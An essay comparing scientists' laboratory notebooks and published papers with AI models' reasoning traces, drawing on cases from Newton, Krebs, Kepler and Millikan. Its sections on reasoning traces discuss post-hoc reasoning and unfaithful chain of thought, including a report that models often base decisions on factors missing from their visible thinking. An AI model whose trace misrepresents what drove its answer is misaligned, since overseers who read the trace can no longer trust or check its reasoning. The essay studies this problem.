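# Laboratory notebooks and published papers as a model for reading AI reasoning traces

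## What are notebooks, papers and reasoning traces records of?

A laboratory notebook is a researcher's working record of an investigation, kept mainly for personal use or for the research group. A published paper presents the result to other people and defends it. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) writes while working on a task, before its final answer. All three look like records of how a conclusion was reached. But notebooks and papers often give different accounts of the same work, and AI researchers similarly worry that a trace may not describe the process that produced the answer.

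The comparison raises the question of whether a reasoning trace is more like a notebook or a published paper. It seems to have no founding text, and it draws on two literatures that developed separately. The first is by philosophers, historians and scientists who wrote about human researchers and made no claims about reasoning traces. The second is by machine-learning researchers who were trying to make models solve problems or to find out how far anyone can trust what models write.

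### Notebooks and papers

Teachers' instructions to students show what a notebook is for. The University of Colorado's *The Laboratory Notebook* asks students to record what they did, "both successfully and unsuccessfully", along with their goals, procedures, analysis and interpretation, in enough detail for another person to repeat the work. Researchers can later use the same record to corroborate what they publish. Michael Faraday, the nineteenth-century English physicist, gave chemistry students similar advice in a manual that Aghayeva quotes in *A Brief History of Lab Notebooks*. He told them to write down results while the things themselves were still in view, because by the end of the day it is hard to remember the order in which things happened.

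Notebooks often fall short of the Colorado standard. Their writers expected few readers, and many notebooks are too abbreviated for outsiders to understand. Faraday's is unusually full, covering about 30,000 experiments over 42 years, including failures. He drew a vertical line beside the paragraphs that went into his papers, so historians can see which parts of the work he published.

A paper has to persuade strangers that a result is right, and the order of events in the laboratory hardly matters for that. As Aghayeva puts it, the path to the results becomes more or less irrelevant once they are good enough to publish, and the author leaves out the dead ends.

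### Medawar's complaint

In a 1963 BBC radio talk, the immunologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar said that the scientific paper is a fraud. In the published text, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), he explained that a paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work. He did not mean that papers misreport facts or that scientists' interpretations are wrong.

Medawar blamed the format of the scientific paper. A biology paper of his day had an introduction, a review of previous work, methods, results and a discussion. The author had to pretend in the results section to have gathered information without any expectations, and had to wait until the discussion to ask whether it meant anything. Medawar traced this convention to the view that science is inductive, meaning that general theories grow out of unprejudiced observation, and he held the philosopher John Stuart Mill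 chiefly responsible for that view. He objected that what people observe always depends on what they have observed before, that Mill had confused discovering an idea with proving it, and that no logic leads with certainty from particular statements to a generalisation that contains more information than they do.

Medawar preferred an account, taken from Karl Popper and, further back, William Whewell, in which a scientist starts with a guess. The guess determines which observations are relevant and which experiments are worth doing. Logic comes in afterwards, when the scientist deduces consequences from the guess and tests them. A paper that omits the guess therefore omits the reason for nearly everything else in it. Medawar wanted authors to put the discussion before the facts and to admit without shame that hypotheses come from imagination.

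Medawar's talk is an argument and contains no documentary evidence. He conceded that his sketch of the typical paper was "rather an exaggeration" and left later speakers to supply facts. The detailed evidence comes from historians such as Frederic Holmes, who compared scientists' notebooks with the papers that came out of them.

Authors now present papers as tests of a hypothesis much more often, which is roughly what Medawar asked for. But Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting "is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, point out that authors may frame the hypothesis to fit observations they already have. A paper can therefore follow Medawar's order of sections and still misdescribe how the research was done. Tregoning (2026), in *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?*, adds that the data in a paper's first figure often come from the last experiment, and that a single narrative may join studies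 that different people did at different times. Tregoning, who works on infectious disease at Imperial College London, offers this as a practising scientist's observation and doesn't count how often it happens.

### Discovery and justification

None of this is obviously a fault. Twenty-five years before Medawar's talk, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the same gap and found nothing wrong with it. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he contrasted how a thinker finds a theorem with how the same thinker presents it to a public, and he called the two sides the context of discovery and the context of justification. Actual thinking, he wrote, is vague and fluctuating and may skip whole groups of steps. The theory of knowledge replaces this with a "rational reconstruction", a chain of justifiable steps from the same starting point to the same conclusion. He wrote that the way a mathematician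 publishes a proof "would almost correspond" to such a reconstruction.

The distinction was meant to separate the theory of knowledge from psychology, as Richardson explains in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*. Reichenbach did not intend his reconstruction as a history of how anyone discovered anything, and he ruled out in advance the objection that real thinking does not go that way. He thought the reconstruction was in a certain sense better than the thinking it replaces, because people may feel that they only now understand what they meant. Later philosophers have been less willing to leave discovery to psychologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* reports wide agreement that empirical studies of real discoveries inform philosophy.

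Medawar and Reichenbach agree that a published argument does not show how the author reached the conclusion, but they disagree about whether authors owe readers that account. The answer depends a good deal on what the reader wants. A valid proof is enough for someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, however the mathematician found it, but not for someone who wants to know how the mathematician came to believe it or would tackle the next problem. Readers of reasoning traces differ in the same way. A student checking an algebra answer can use a trace as a proof, while a person checking whether a model is behaving safely wants to know what actually caused its output.

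### How a model produces a reasoning trace

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Each run passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation that can go into any one token. A model that writes intermediate text before answering gets many more runs than one that has to answer at once, and each run takes the earlier text as input.

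The notation in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) is convenient here: C is everything the model receives, R is the trace and A is the final answer. Writing r and a for the individual tokens of the trace and the answer, the probability of a whole output is

$$P(R, A \mid C) = \prod_i P(r_i \mid C, r_{<i}) \; \prod_j P(a_j \mid C, R, a_{<j})$$

The first product covers the trace, where each token depends on the prompt and on the trace so far. The second covers the answer, where each token may depend on the prompt, the whole trace and the answer so far. The formula also allows for a model that would give the same answer whatever the trace contained. Post-hoc reasoning is trace text that a model generates after its answer is fixed internally, and experimenters can test for it.

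Early work on reasoning traces aimed at getting sums right. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the training text worked through 9 + 7 (write 6, carry 1) and 2 + 5 + 1 (write 8, carry 0) before giving 86. The models trained on numbers of up to eight digits and were then tested on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one did better the larger they were. The scratchpad lets a model store an intermediate result as text and refer back to it, which is one use of a notebook. Its content is less like a notebook's, because the researchers had written out the schoolbook procedure with no wrong turns and the models learned to reproduce that.

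A year later Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect with no extra training by putting a few worked examples, typically eight, before the question. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 when the examples gave only questions and answers, but when they also showed the working, it subtracted, added and replied 9. The researchers acknowledged that such text resembles a solution, but they called it a chain of thought because it mimics a step-by-step thought process and because solutions and explanations usually come after the answer.

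When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning to after the answer, accuracy fell back to about the level of no reasoning at all, and a row of dots in place of the reasoning did no better. So the reasoning text did help the model solve those arithmetic problems. They also read 50 traces from one model that ended in correct answers and found all but two logically and mathematically sound. But a sound trace isn't proof that the model used it to reach its answer, and Wei and colleagues wrote cautiously that a chain of thought suggests how a model "might have arrived" at an answer.

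In both projects people supplied the pattern for the trace. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs, reduced this dependence on people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model named R1-Zero that learned without human examples of reasoning. For each question, the training software drew 16 outputs and scored each one for a correct final answer and for keeping the reasoning inside the designated markers. It then made outputs that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. No reward depended on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew longer and came to include checks and alternative approaches. In one trace, the model interrupts a derivation with "Wait, wait" and goes back to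 the original equation.

A researcher would have kept that passage in a notebook but cut it from a paper. Passages like it are probably the main reason a trace looks like a notebook. But the training reward favoured whatever text led to correct answers, and text can do that without accurately describing the underlying computation. R1-Zero's traces also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so for the released model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of conversational thinking and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

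### Raw trace, summary and answer

People who say they have read a model's reasoning may mean different texts. The raw trace is the unedited reasoning the model generated. A trace summary is a shortened or rewritten version, usually produced by another model. The final answer is the text addressed to the user.

Raw traces are ordinary text that the model has learned to put in a separate channel before its answer, as the programmer Ronacher explains in *What Is Reasoning* (2026). Models whose weights anyone can download show this text, but the large commercial services mostly do not. OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning and offers an optional summary instead, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*. In the guide's example, the answer is one sentence naming Paris as the capital of France, and the summary is a paragraph about keeping the answer brief. Anthropic returned summaries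 for its Claude 4 models, but for Claude 5 and later it hides the thinking text unless a developer asks for a summary. A finding about raw traces therefore may not hold for what users of these products see.

### Faithfulness

AI researchers' term for Medawar's concern is faithfulness, which is how accurately a trace describes the process that produced the answer. The definition is older than reasoning models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) applied it to explanations of language software in general and distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the program made the prediction. They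 suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on the explanation.

They also argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by reading explanations and judging their quality. Anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. Reasoning traces strongly tempt readers to judge faithfulness this way. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares traces to what a tutor might say while helping someone study, which describes their plausibility. Anthropic has reported that its models very often base decisions on factors that do not appear in their visible thinking.

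Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation is an approximation and loses something. Likewise, no notebook contains everything its owner thought, but historians still learn a great deal from notebooks. Historians have the advantage of being able to compare the notebook with the paper. A raw trace has no earlier text behind it, only the network's numerical activity, so a researcher who wants to check the trace has to examine that activity or change something and see whether the answer changes too.

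### Three differences to look for

The complaints about papers come down to three kinds of change, and each has a possible counterpart in a trace.

The simplest omission is that a paper leaves out the approaches that failed. R1-Zero's traces include some failed approaches, but a summary of a trace may drop them, and a model may also reject an option without writing about it.

Tregoning describes papers that reorder the steps of the research, with the last experiment in the first figure. A raw reasoning trace preserves the order of writing because a model adds tokens strictly in sequence. However, the model may have settled things in a different order.

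Retrofitted logic is a justification that someone comes up with after reaching a conclusion but presents as how they reached it, like the after-the-fact hypotheses that worry Howitt and Wilson. The counterpart in a model is post-hoc reasoning.

A trace could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might be full of abandoned attempts, like a notebook, even though the answer was fixed from the start. So the question of whether a trace is more like a notebook or a paper may have no single answer.

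Two recent works come close to making this comparison. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) applies the language of AI to papers, listing a "scientific chain of thought" among the things a paper is made of. *Sparks of Science* (2025) applies the language of notebooks to AI. Its prompt gives a model the full text of a paper and asks for the "Scientist's Ideation Notebook" behind it, written in the first person, with questions, backtracking and a breakthrough insight. The output should look much like a notebook, but the model has only the published paper to work from, so any false start that the paper does not report is invented.

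## How do published papers differ from the notebooks behind them?

Historians have studied this question one scientist at a time, because the answer depends on which records survive. Frederic Holmes, who did much of this work, studied the notebooks of the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, the physiologist Claude Bernard and the biochemist Hans Krebs. For his 1974 book on Bernard, he used notebooks from 1842 to 1848, and the research he reconstructed from them differed a good deal from the idealised version in Bernard's *Introduction to the Study of Experimental Medicine*.

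Enough historians were doing similar work that the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin held a workshop on it. The resulting book, *Reworking the Bench* (Holmes, Renn and Rheinberger, 2003), was the first general treatment of research notes as historical sources. Its 15 studies run from the early modern period to the present. They include studies of the notebooks of Ivan Pavlov, of Krebs and his assistant Kurt Henseleit, and of Luigi Galvani, who experimented on electricity in frogs. A reviewer, Ariane Dröscher, concluded that historians need research notes to see the parts of research that articles and autobiographies leave hidden.

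### How historians make the comparison

The historian first has to establish what each document is and when its author wrote it, which can be difficult. Perrin (1989), in *Document, Text and Myth*, describes sorting Lavoisier's papers at the Academy of Sciences in Paris, which include several drafts of some texts. One text had a heavily reworked draft of four pages and a second draft of seven half-pages, both in Lavoisier's hand, while the recopied versions were in a different file. Perrin also suspects that an earlier editor printed one manuscript under the wrong title. The editor seems to have taken the title from an old folder that Lavoisier had labelled, but the folder probably belonged to another document stored beside it. A mistake like that can date an idea to the wrong month, and then any claim about the order of the author's thinking is wrong too.

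The historian next works out what each experiment was for. Notebooks often give the substances and the numbers without the reason, so the historian infers it from what came before and after. The historian then compares the entries with the published text. Faraday made this easy by marking the paragraphs he reused, but usually someone has to match substances, dates and measurements one by one. Some entries have no counterpart in the paper, some appear there in a different order, and some statements in the paper have no matching entry.

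Historians bring a bias of their own. Because they know how the research turned out, they can be tempted to pick out the entries that point towards the result and pass over the rest. The chemist Marcellin Berthelot, who described Lavoisier's notebooks in 1902, found the experiments on phosphoric acid of little interest, and Perrin blames his habit of judging them by later chemistry. Holmes's remedy was to narrate the work day by day without compressing it. The physician David Weatherall explains in his review of Holmes's book *Investigative Pathways* that such narratives can at least partly dispel the illusion that research follows a logical course to an inevitable conclusion (*In search of that Eureka moment*, Times Higher Education, 2005).

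Schickore (2008) notes in *Doing Science, Writing Science* that philosophers, historians and sociologists all take for granted that papers differ from practice, but disagree about what this implies for scientific knowledge. Holmes wanted to understand how research works, and said repeatedly that he was not looking for dishonesty.

### What Newton left out

Isaac Newton's *Opticks* (1704) is a fairly clean case of omission. From the 1670s to the 1690s Newton kept research notes on light, mostly on unbound sheets, and Aghayeva compares them with the book, following the historian Alan Shapiro. One set, probably from 1671, concerns the coloured rings that appear when a slightly curved lens rests on a flat piece of glass. Newton did not start with measurements. He started with propositions, which he deduced by supposing that light consists of small particles, and the first of them predicted that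 the areas of successive circles would increase in equal steps. A circle's area is proportional to the square of its diameter, so if $d_n$ is the diameter of the $n$th circle, the prediction amounts to

$$d_{n+1}^2 - d_n^2 = \text{constant}$$

Newton then measured the diameters and showed that their squares did increase by a constant amount. He averaged his measurements, which astronomers already did but experimental physicists of the time almost never did.

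The *Opticks* presents the results in a highly polished form, leaving out the physical models that Newton reasoned from and his long effort to measure precisely. His measurements were accurate to within 1 or 2 percent, which was remarkable for the seventeenth century, but they did not fit the mathematical laws perfectly, and the book shows few of the steps from the measurements to the laws. It also omits the guess that Newton used to decide what to measure, which Medawar wanted authors to include.

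Newton seems to have thrown away most of his raw data once he had written up a study, and very little of it survives apart from some late experiments on diffraction. So a historian who compares Newton's surviving notes with the *Opticks* is mostly comparing one written-up version with a later, more polished one. The book must have differed more from the work at the bench than it does from the notes.

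Publication can also make an account more obscure. George Starkey, a seventeenth-century alchemist, labelled the steps in his notebooks as conjectures, probable conclusions, observations or criticisms, and he used a Latin phrase meaning "refuted by fire" to mark ideas that failed a test. The book that historians attribute to him describes the same sort of chemistry in terms of fiery dragons, rabid dogs and the doves of Diana. His private notes are both a better record and a better explanation than the book. Authors write public texts to suit their readers' expectations, and readers of scientific papers expect a clear argument.

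### An experiment that lost its number

Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl left a whole experiment out of their 1958 paper, which gave strong evidence that a DNA molecule copies itself by separating into two halves, each of which becomes part of a new molecule. They grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, switched them to ordinary nitrogen, and took samples as the bacteria multiplied. Then they spun the DNA in a centrifuge, in a solution denser towards one end, so that heavy, half-heavy and light molecules collected in separate bands. The bands in the published photographs are exactly where the theory predicts.

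Meselson and Stahl admitted in a 1965 memoir that their published experiment 1 was not their first attempt. The second and third experiments "worked beautifully; so we renumbered them 1 and 2". In his 1995 talk *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography*, Holmes describes trying to find the original number one. The laboratory notebook had disappeared, but in 1992 Meselson recovered the log of the centrifuge runs and the accompanying films. Holmes matched the published experiment 1 with runs between 23 and 30 October 1957. The log also contains an earlier experiment of the same type, from 15 to 20 October.

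Meselson told Holmes that the experiment went wrong because he mixed up the tubes. Stahl had warned him that this would happen if he switched some bacteria from heavy to light nitrogen and others from light to heavy in the same experiment, but Meselson, working alone, did so anyway. The notation in the log fits an experiment run in both directions.

Meselson also remembered seeing three sharp bands on the film that night, realising that the middle one settled the question, and running across the street to a party to shout about it. But none of the films from that experiment shows three bands. The one that best fits his story has only two, with the middle one missing. The margin of the log does have a sketch of three bands, apparently in Meselson's hand. Holmes suggested that the sketch was a prediction and that Meselson had later remembered it as the result. Meselson persuaded him that this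 could not be right. The two men then spent more than three hours going through all the documents, but could not produce an account that fitted both the records and the memory.

They did agree that the films from the failed attempt contain the first signs that the experiment would work. Leaving out that attempt doesn't weaken the evidence for how DNA copies itself, since the later runs were better. But that attempt first gave the paper's authors reason to expect success, so without it the paper doesn't show when or why they became confident.

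### The urea cycle, step by step

Krebs's work on urea has much fuller records. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Discovery of the Urea Cycle*, the complete notebooks of both Krebs and Henseleit survive. The National Archives' *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir Hans Adolf Krebs* notes that Krebs brought his notebooks to England when he left Germany. Henseleit, who had carried out many of the experiments, kept a separate notebook, which Krebs recovered from Henseleit's widow in 1978. Holmes's *Hans Krebs* (1991) draws on both the notebooks and five years of interviews with Krebs.

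The chemistry is easiest to follow in the tidy order, so that order comes first. Zouhar (2013), in *Jak Krebs přišel na syntézu močoviny* (Czech for "how Krebs worked out urea synthesis"), retells the story and refers readers to the 1932 paper and a 1973 article by Krebs. Animals have to get rid of the nitrogen left over when they break down amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Ammonia is poisonous, so the liver turns the nitrogen into urea. Krebs, then working in Freiburg, kept thin slices of liver alive in a salt solution, added different substances, and measured how much urea appeared. He wanted to know whether the rate depended on which amino acid the liver was breaking down, and whether the nitrogen had to come off as ammonia first.

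Unexpectedly, the slices made urea faster than in any other test when the solution contained both the amino acid ornithine and plenty of ammonia. Biochemists already knew that a liver enzyme splits another amino acid, arginine, into urea and ornithine. This suggested that arginine might be involved, but it did not explain why adding ornithine, a product of the split, should speed up urea production.

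When Krebs used less ornithine, he found that one molecule of it, with ammonia present, could lead to as many as twenty molecules of urea. Ornithine could not simply be supplying the nitrogen, because it has only two nitrogen atoms and could contribute to at most two urea molecules. It had to be acting like a catalyst, which takes part in a reaction and comes out again at the end. Since splitting arginine releases ornithine, Krebs proposed that the liver turns ornithine into arginine, splits the arginine to get urea, and starts again with the same ornithine.

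One difficulty remained. To make arginine from ornithine in a single step, four molecules would have to meet at once: the ornithine, a carbon dioxide and two ammonias. Krebs therefore looked for something in between and tried citrulline, which chemists had just isolated from watermelon. It had a similar effect to ornithine. Kulkarni and Simon (1990), in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, set out the resulting cycle as three reactions:

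$$\text{ornithine} + \text{NH}_3 + \text{CO}_2 \rightarrow \text{citrulline} + \text{H}_2\text{O}$$

$$\text{citrulline} + \text{NH}_3 \rightarrow \text{arginine} + \text{H}_2\text{O}$$

$$\text{arginine} + \text{H}_2\text{O} \rightarrow \text{ornithine} + \text{urea}$$

Adding the three together cancels the ornithine, citrulline and arginine, and leaves two ammonias and a carbon dioxide going in, and one urea and one water coming out. (Later biochemists found further intermediates.)

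In this version, each experiment answers a question raised by the previous one, and ornithine turns up during a survey of amino acids. Krebs also recalled it that way in his 1973 article, writing that the team found the ornithine effect while measuring urea production under many conditions, including mixtures of ammonia and amino acids.

Holmes and Krebs went through Henseleit's notebook together in August 1978. They easily found the crucial experiment, which Krebs recognised at once. The entries just before it record tests of substances involved in breaking down carbohydrates, not a survey of amino acids. Krebs had tried some amino acids earlier and seemed to be moving away from them when ornithine suddenly appeared. Holmes asked whether anything had turned his attention to it. Krebs replied that some amino acids were in stock and others had to be ordered, so the sequence of tests sometimes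 depended only on what was available. He said he had been testing all sorts of substances "without any too specific ideas".

Holmes was not convinced, and his reasons show how much a historian has to add to a notebook to infer a motive from it. Krebs had concentrated on a few substances, mainly the most common amino acids, and varied the conditions rather than testing a wide variety of substances. The notebook listed Hoffmann-La Roche as the supplier of the ornithine, so Holmes obtained the company's 1932 catalogue and found that ornithine was one of the most expensive amino acids it sold. Krebs had very little money and had not yet tried many of the cheaper ones. Holmes also knew that Krebs had briefly considered the idea that one of urea's two nitrogen atoms comes from ammonia and the other directly from an amino acid. Anyone testing that idea might well choose ornithine, because it has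 a second nitrogen group that most amino acids lack.

If Holmes was right, Krebs chose ornithine because he thought it might donate nitrogen, found that it did something quite different, and then forgot his original idea. Holmes published this as a conjecture and said that Krebs disagreed. Krebs read the paper, thought about it "again and again", and wrote back in June 1980 that as far as he could recall, no particular hunch had been involved. When Holmes wrote the biography, he left the question open because he decided that his evidence was not strong enough to overrule Krebs's memory. A small sample of ornithine might have been lying around for some reason since forgotten.

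The order of experiments differs modestly between the two records. The 1973 account places ornithine among the amino-acid experiments, while the notebook places it after a run of experiments on something else. The dispute is over why Krebs tried ornithine, which the notebook doesn't explain. The case also reverses Medawar's complaint, since Krebs said he really had worked without a specific expectation, while the historian, Holmes, suspected a hypothesis. Holmes admitted that if he had trusted Krebs less, he might have dismissed the account as an attempt to look like an unprejudiced experimenter.

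People who build computer models of scientific reasoning have also studied this discovery. Kulkarni and Simon's program, KEKADA, uses strategies they extracted from records of scientists' behavior. It sets an expected range for each experiment, and when a result falls outside that range, it drops its other plans and tries to explain the result. In their illustration, the expected rate of urea formation is 2 to 10 units and the result is 20. To test whether other chemicals in a class behave the same way, the program selects them by cost and availability, the considerations that Krebs and Holmes argued about. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science later edited both notebooks and built its own simulation of the discovery, partly to study where hypotheses come from and how researchers find and correct mistakes.

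A simulation that arrives at the urea cycle shows that its rules could have led there from the early experiments, but it doesn't show that Krebs used them. KEKADA, as Kulkarni and Simon describe it, also can't explain why Krebs ran the ornithine experiment, because it takes that experiment's surprising result as its input.

Even the name of the discovery is partly a later addition. In 1932 Krebs wrote of a *Kreislauf* of ornithine, usually translated as "circulation", borrowing a phrase that the biochemist Otto Meyerhof had used for lactic acid. According to an account from the GDCh, the German chemists' society, he used neither the German word *Zyklus* nor the circular diagram now in textbooks. English-speaking biochemists turned his *Kreislauf* of ornithine into the "ornithine cycle". Years later students would ask Krebs how he had known that his other famous cycle, the citric acid cycle,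 ran clockwise, and he had to explain that it was only a diagram.

### From entries to argument

*Constructing a scientific paper* starts with a finished paper by William Henry Howell, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University who studied blood clotting, and works back to his notebook. This reverses the order of the Krebs case, which starts from the notebook. Howell recorded experiments on prothrombin, one of the substances in blood that make it clot, in a notebook of 1913 and 1914. He then used the notebook to write the paper, published in 1914, in which he defended his theory of how prothrombin becomes active. The study divides the published text into narrative and argumentative elements and traces both to the laboratory work in the notebook.

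The study finds a close connection between the two texts, in contrast to the more dramatic cases. Howell built the paper out of notebook material rather than inventing a separate story for his readers. But the notebook followed the experiments as he did them, while in the paper he had to justify a theory, and a late experiment may be the best place to begin an argument. Much of the reordering that people complain about probably arises this way, without anyone intending to disguise the history.

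For *The Manufacture of Knowledge* (1981), the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina spent about a year observing scientists at a research centre in Berkeley, California, many of whom worked on plant proteins. She compared successive drafts of one of their papers with the laboratory work she had seen. Between the first draft and the last, the authors and their colleagues deleted some statements, changed how strongly they asserted others, and moved material around. In the laboratory, the scientists had taken up a method because it looked promising and they had the means to try it, but the paper's introduction presented the work as a response to a general need for protein.

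Historians usually have a notebook and a published paper and must guess what happened in between. Knorr-Cetina had both the drafts and her own observations, so her study is a useful check on their work. The first draft she examined already differed from what had happened in the laboratory, so later editing accounts for only part of the difference between the laboratory work and the published paper. Several people contributed to that editing, so it would be hard to treat the final version as a record of any one person's thinking.

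### Private doubt and public confidence

A paper can include the right experiments in the right order and still give a false impression of how sure the author was. In his 1998 book on Lavoisier's early research, Holmes described a man who announced a momentous theory with great self-assurance in public but was much more anxious in his notebooks.

Most chemists of the 1770s thought that a burning substance gives something off, which they called phlogiston. Lavoisier came to think that it takes up air instead. In the autumn of 1772 he found that phosphorus and sulphur gain weight when they burn. On 1 November he wrote a short note on this and had the Academy's secretary keep it under seal, so that he could later prove he had made the discovery first.

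In Perrin's reconstruction, Lavoisier had some suggestive evidence at that point but had not shown directly that air entered the acids produced by burning. When phosphorus burned under a bell jar, one would expect the heat and vapours to push outwards and escape under the rim, but air flowing in seemed to drive the visible vapours back. Lavoisier also knew that the burning soon stopped without new air, and he found support in earlier experiments by the English scientist Stephen Hales. Only about a week passed between the sulphur experiment and the sealed note, so Perrin thinks it unlikely that Lavoisier had time to repeat Hales's work himself. He had probably just reread it with the new idea in mind.

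Perrin adds that this is probably one of several places where Lavoisier overstated how many experiments he had done, expecting to do the rest before he published. The text implies work he had not yet carried out, which is a different fault from leaving out a dead end. Because he did much of that work later, a reader of the eventual publications would have no reason to notice. Historians can detect the overstatement only because they can date the notebooks.

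A paper's date can also mislead readers about when the work was done. Lavoisier's notebooks show that in the autumn of 1773 he studied how phosphoric acid combines with various earths, alkalis and metals. He ran out of acid and intended to make more, but never found time for the tedious preparation. In March 1777 he presented the results as they stood. Anyone who dated the experiments by the presentation would be more than three years off, and might link them to a stage in his thinking that he had not yet reached when he did them.

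Notebooks contain confidence as well as doubt. Early in 1773, Lavoisier wrote in a laboratory notebook that his planned research seemed destined to bring about a revolution in physics and chemistry. Holmes's contrast is a judgment about the whole run of entries, in which experiments went wrong and explanations had to change, so one quotation would not settle it either way.

### Kepler's account of his own mistakes

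An account that includes many failures isn't necessarily closer to how the work was done, as Johannes Kepler's *Astronomia nova* (1609) shows. The book sets out his discovery that Mars moves around the sun in an ellipse, and it is full of false starts. Kepler describes a model that gave the planet's direction from the sun very accurately but its distance wrongly. When he adjusted the model to improve the distances, it missed some of the observed directions by eight arcminutes, or about an eighth of a degree. He trusted the observations, which came from the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, too much to ignore the discrepancy, so he gave up the model. Later he tried an egg-shaped orbit and abandoned that too. He tells readers who find one of the calculations tedious to pity him, since he had to go through it at least seventy times. He also compares himself to Columbus and Magellan, whose readers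 would be sorry to miss the story of how they lost their way.

Kepler's *Astronomia nova* reads much more like a notebook than the *Opticks* does. Late in the book, Kepler gives a table of positions and distances for Mars. He presents the figures as derived from observations by triangulation, which would make them an independent test of the theory. William Donahue, who translated the book into English, checked some of the calculations and reported in *Kepler's Fabricated Figures* (1988) that the figures could not have come from the observations in the way Kepler described. Kepler had computed them from the theory, so their agreement with it proved nothing.

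This is a clear example of retrofitted logic. The orbit of Mars is very nearly an ellipse, and Donahue's finding concerns one table in a long book. But a reader who had followed Kepler's candid accounts of his failures over many chapters would have had little reason to suspect that table.

James Voelkel went further in *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova* (2001). Using Kepler's letters and manuscripts, he argued that Kepler told the story of his search in order to persuade. Kepler wanted to base astronomy on physical causes, the forces that move the planets, but most astronomers of his time thought such causes were outside their field. His correspondence, especially with the astronomer David Fabricius, had shown him what they would object to. He could lead readers through the models they would have preferred, show each one failing, and leave his own approach as the only one remaining.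 Kepler did try models that failed, but he chose which failures to include and where to put them for their effect on other astronomers.

Before Donahue's recalculation and Voelkel's work on the manuscripts, readers easily mistook the book's frankness for evidence that it was a faithful record. Readers can make the same mistake with a reasoning trace that includes abandoned attempts. The "Wait, wait" in R1-Zero's trace shows that the model wrote a change of direction at that point. Readers cannot tell from the words alone whether the underlying computation also changed direction there, just as Kepler's readers could not have learned about the table from his frankness.

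## When does a tidied account mislead its readers?

Kepler's table and Meselson and Stahl's renumbered experiments both misdescribe what happened, but only the table gave readers evidence that did not exist. Many cases are harder to classify. Two of the best known, both with surviving notebooks, are Robert Millikan's measurement of the charge on the electron and Louis Pasteur's public trial of an anthrax vaccine.

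### Millikan's missing drops

Millikan, an American physicist, wanted to show that electric charge comes in equal units and to measure the unit. He watched single droplets of oil between two metal plates. With the plates switched off, a drop fell at a steady speed $v_1$, and with them on, the electric field pulled it upwards at a speed $v_2$. Wilcox (2016), in *Robert A. Millikan meets the credibility revolution*, gives the full formula for the charge on the drop. Leaving out gravity and the densities of oil and air, it comes to

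$$e_n \propto \frac{\mu^{3/2}\,(v_1+v_2)\sqrt{v_1}}{F}$$

where $\mu$ is the viscosity of the air and $F$ the strength of the field. Millikan then changed the charge on the same drop, often by bringing radium near it, and timed it again. If charge comes in units, all the charges he measured on one drop should be whole-number multiples of the same amount.

Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist in Vienna, reported a much smaller value from a similar experiment and argued that "subelectrons" existed, as APS's *August, 1913* recounts. Millikan improved his experiment and in 1913 published a new value based on 58 drops. He wrote, with emphasis, that this was "not a selected group of drops" but all the drops he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days. In a 1917 book he repeated the claim and added "no single drop being omitted".

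His notebooks, available in facsimile in Caltech Archives' *Robert A. Millikan Oil Drop Experiment Notebooks*, contain many more drops than that. The historian Gerald Holton drew attention to the discrepancy in *Subelectrons, Presuppositions, and the Millikan-Ehrenhaft Dispute* (1978), and the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin later reanalysed the data. Allchin (1992), in *Flirting with Fraud*, draws on both and gives the total as 175 drops, so the paper includes about a third of them. Not all the omitted drops contradict what Millikan wrote. He observed the first 68 drops before 13 February 1912, the date of the earliest drop in the paper, and the other 107 over the next nine weeks or so, ending on 16 April. If that period is his 60 days, he left out 49 of the drops he observed in it.

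The remarks Millikan wrote beside the entries for individual drops look bad at first. They include "Publish this Beautiful one", "Won't work" and "Too high by 1%". He was evidently calculating the charge as he went and comparing it with the value he expected. Franklin called it a "disquieting notion" that Millikan might have selected data to support his preconceptions.

Other entries record respectable reasons for excluding a drop. On 10 April 1912 Millikan wrote "Beauty Publish", then crossed it out and put "Brownian came in", meaning that random jostling by air molecules had spoiled the timing. Elsewhere he noted convection currents, a possible double drop, an uneven field and an uncertain voltage. He left out 12 drops because they needed an unreliable extra correction to the law of air resistance. Allchin takes "Error high will not use" to mean that two ways of calculating the charge from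 the same drop had disagreed, though it sounds like a complaint about the answer. Millikan abandoned some drops without calculating a charge at all, so he can't have rejected those for giving the wrong one. He also excluded fewer drops as the weeks went by, as one would expect if his technique was improving.

Franklin recalculated the charge from various selections of the raw data, and the result did not change substantially. He also found that Millikan had thrown out drops that suited his expectations as well as drops that didn't. But the exclusions made the published values vary less than the full set, so the measurement looked more precise than it was.

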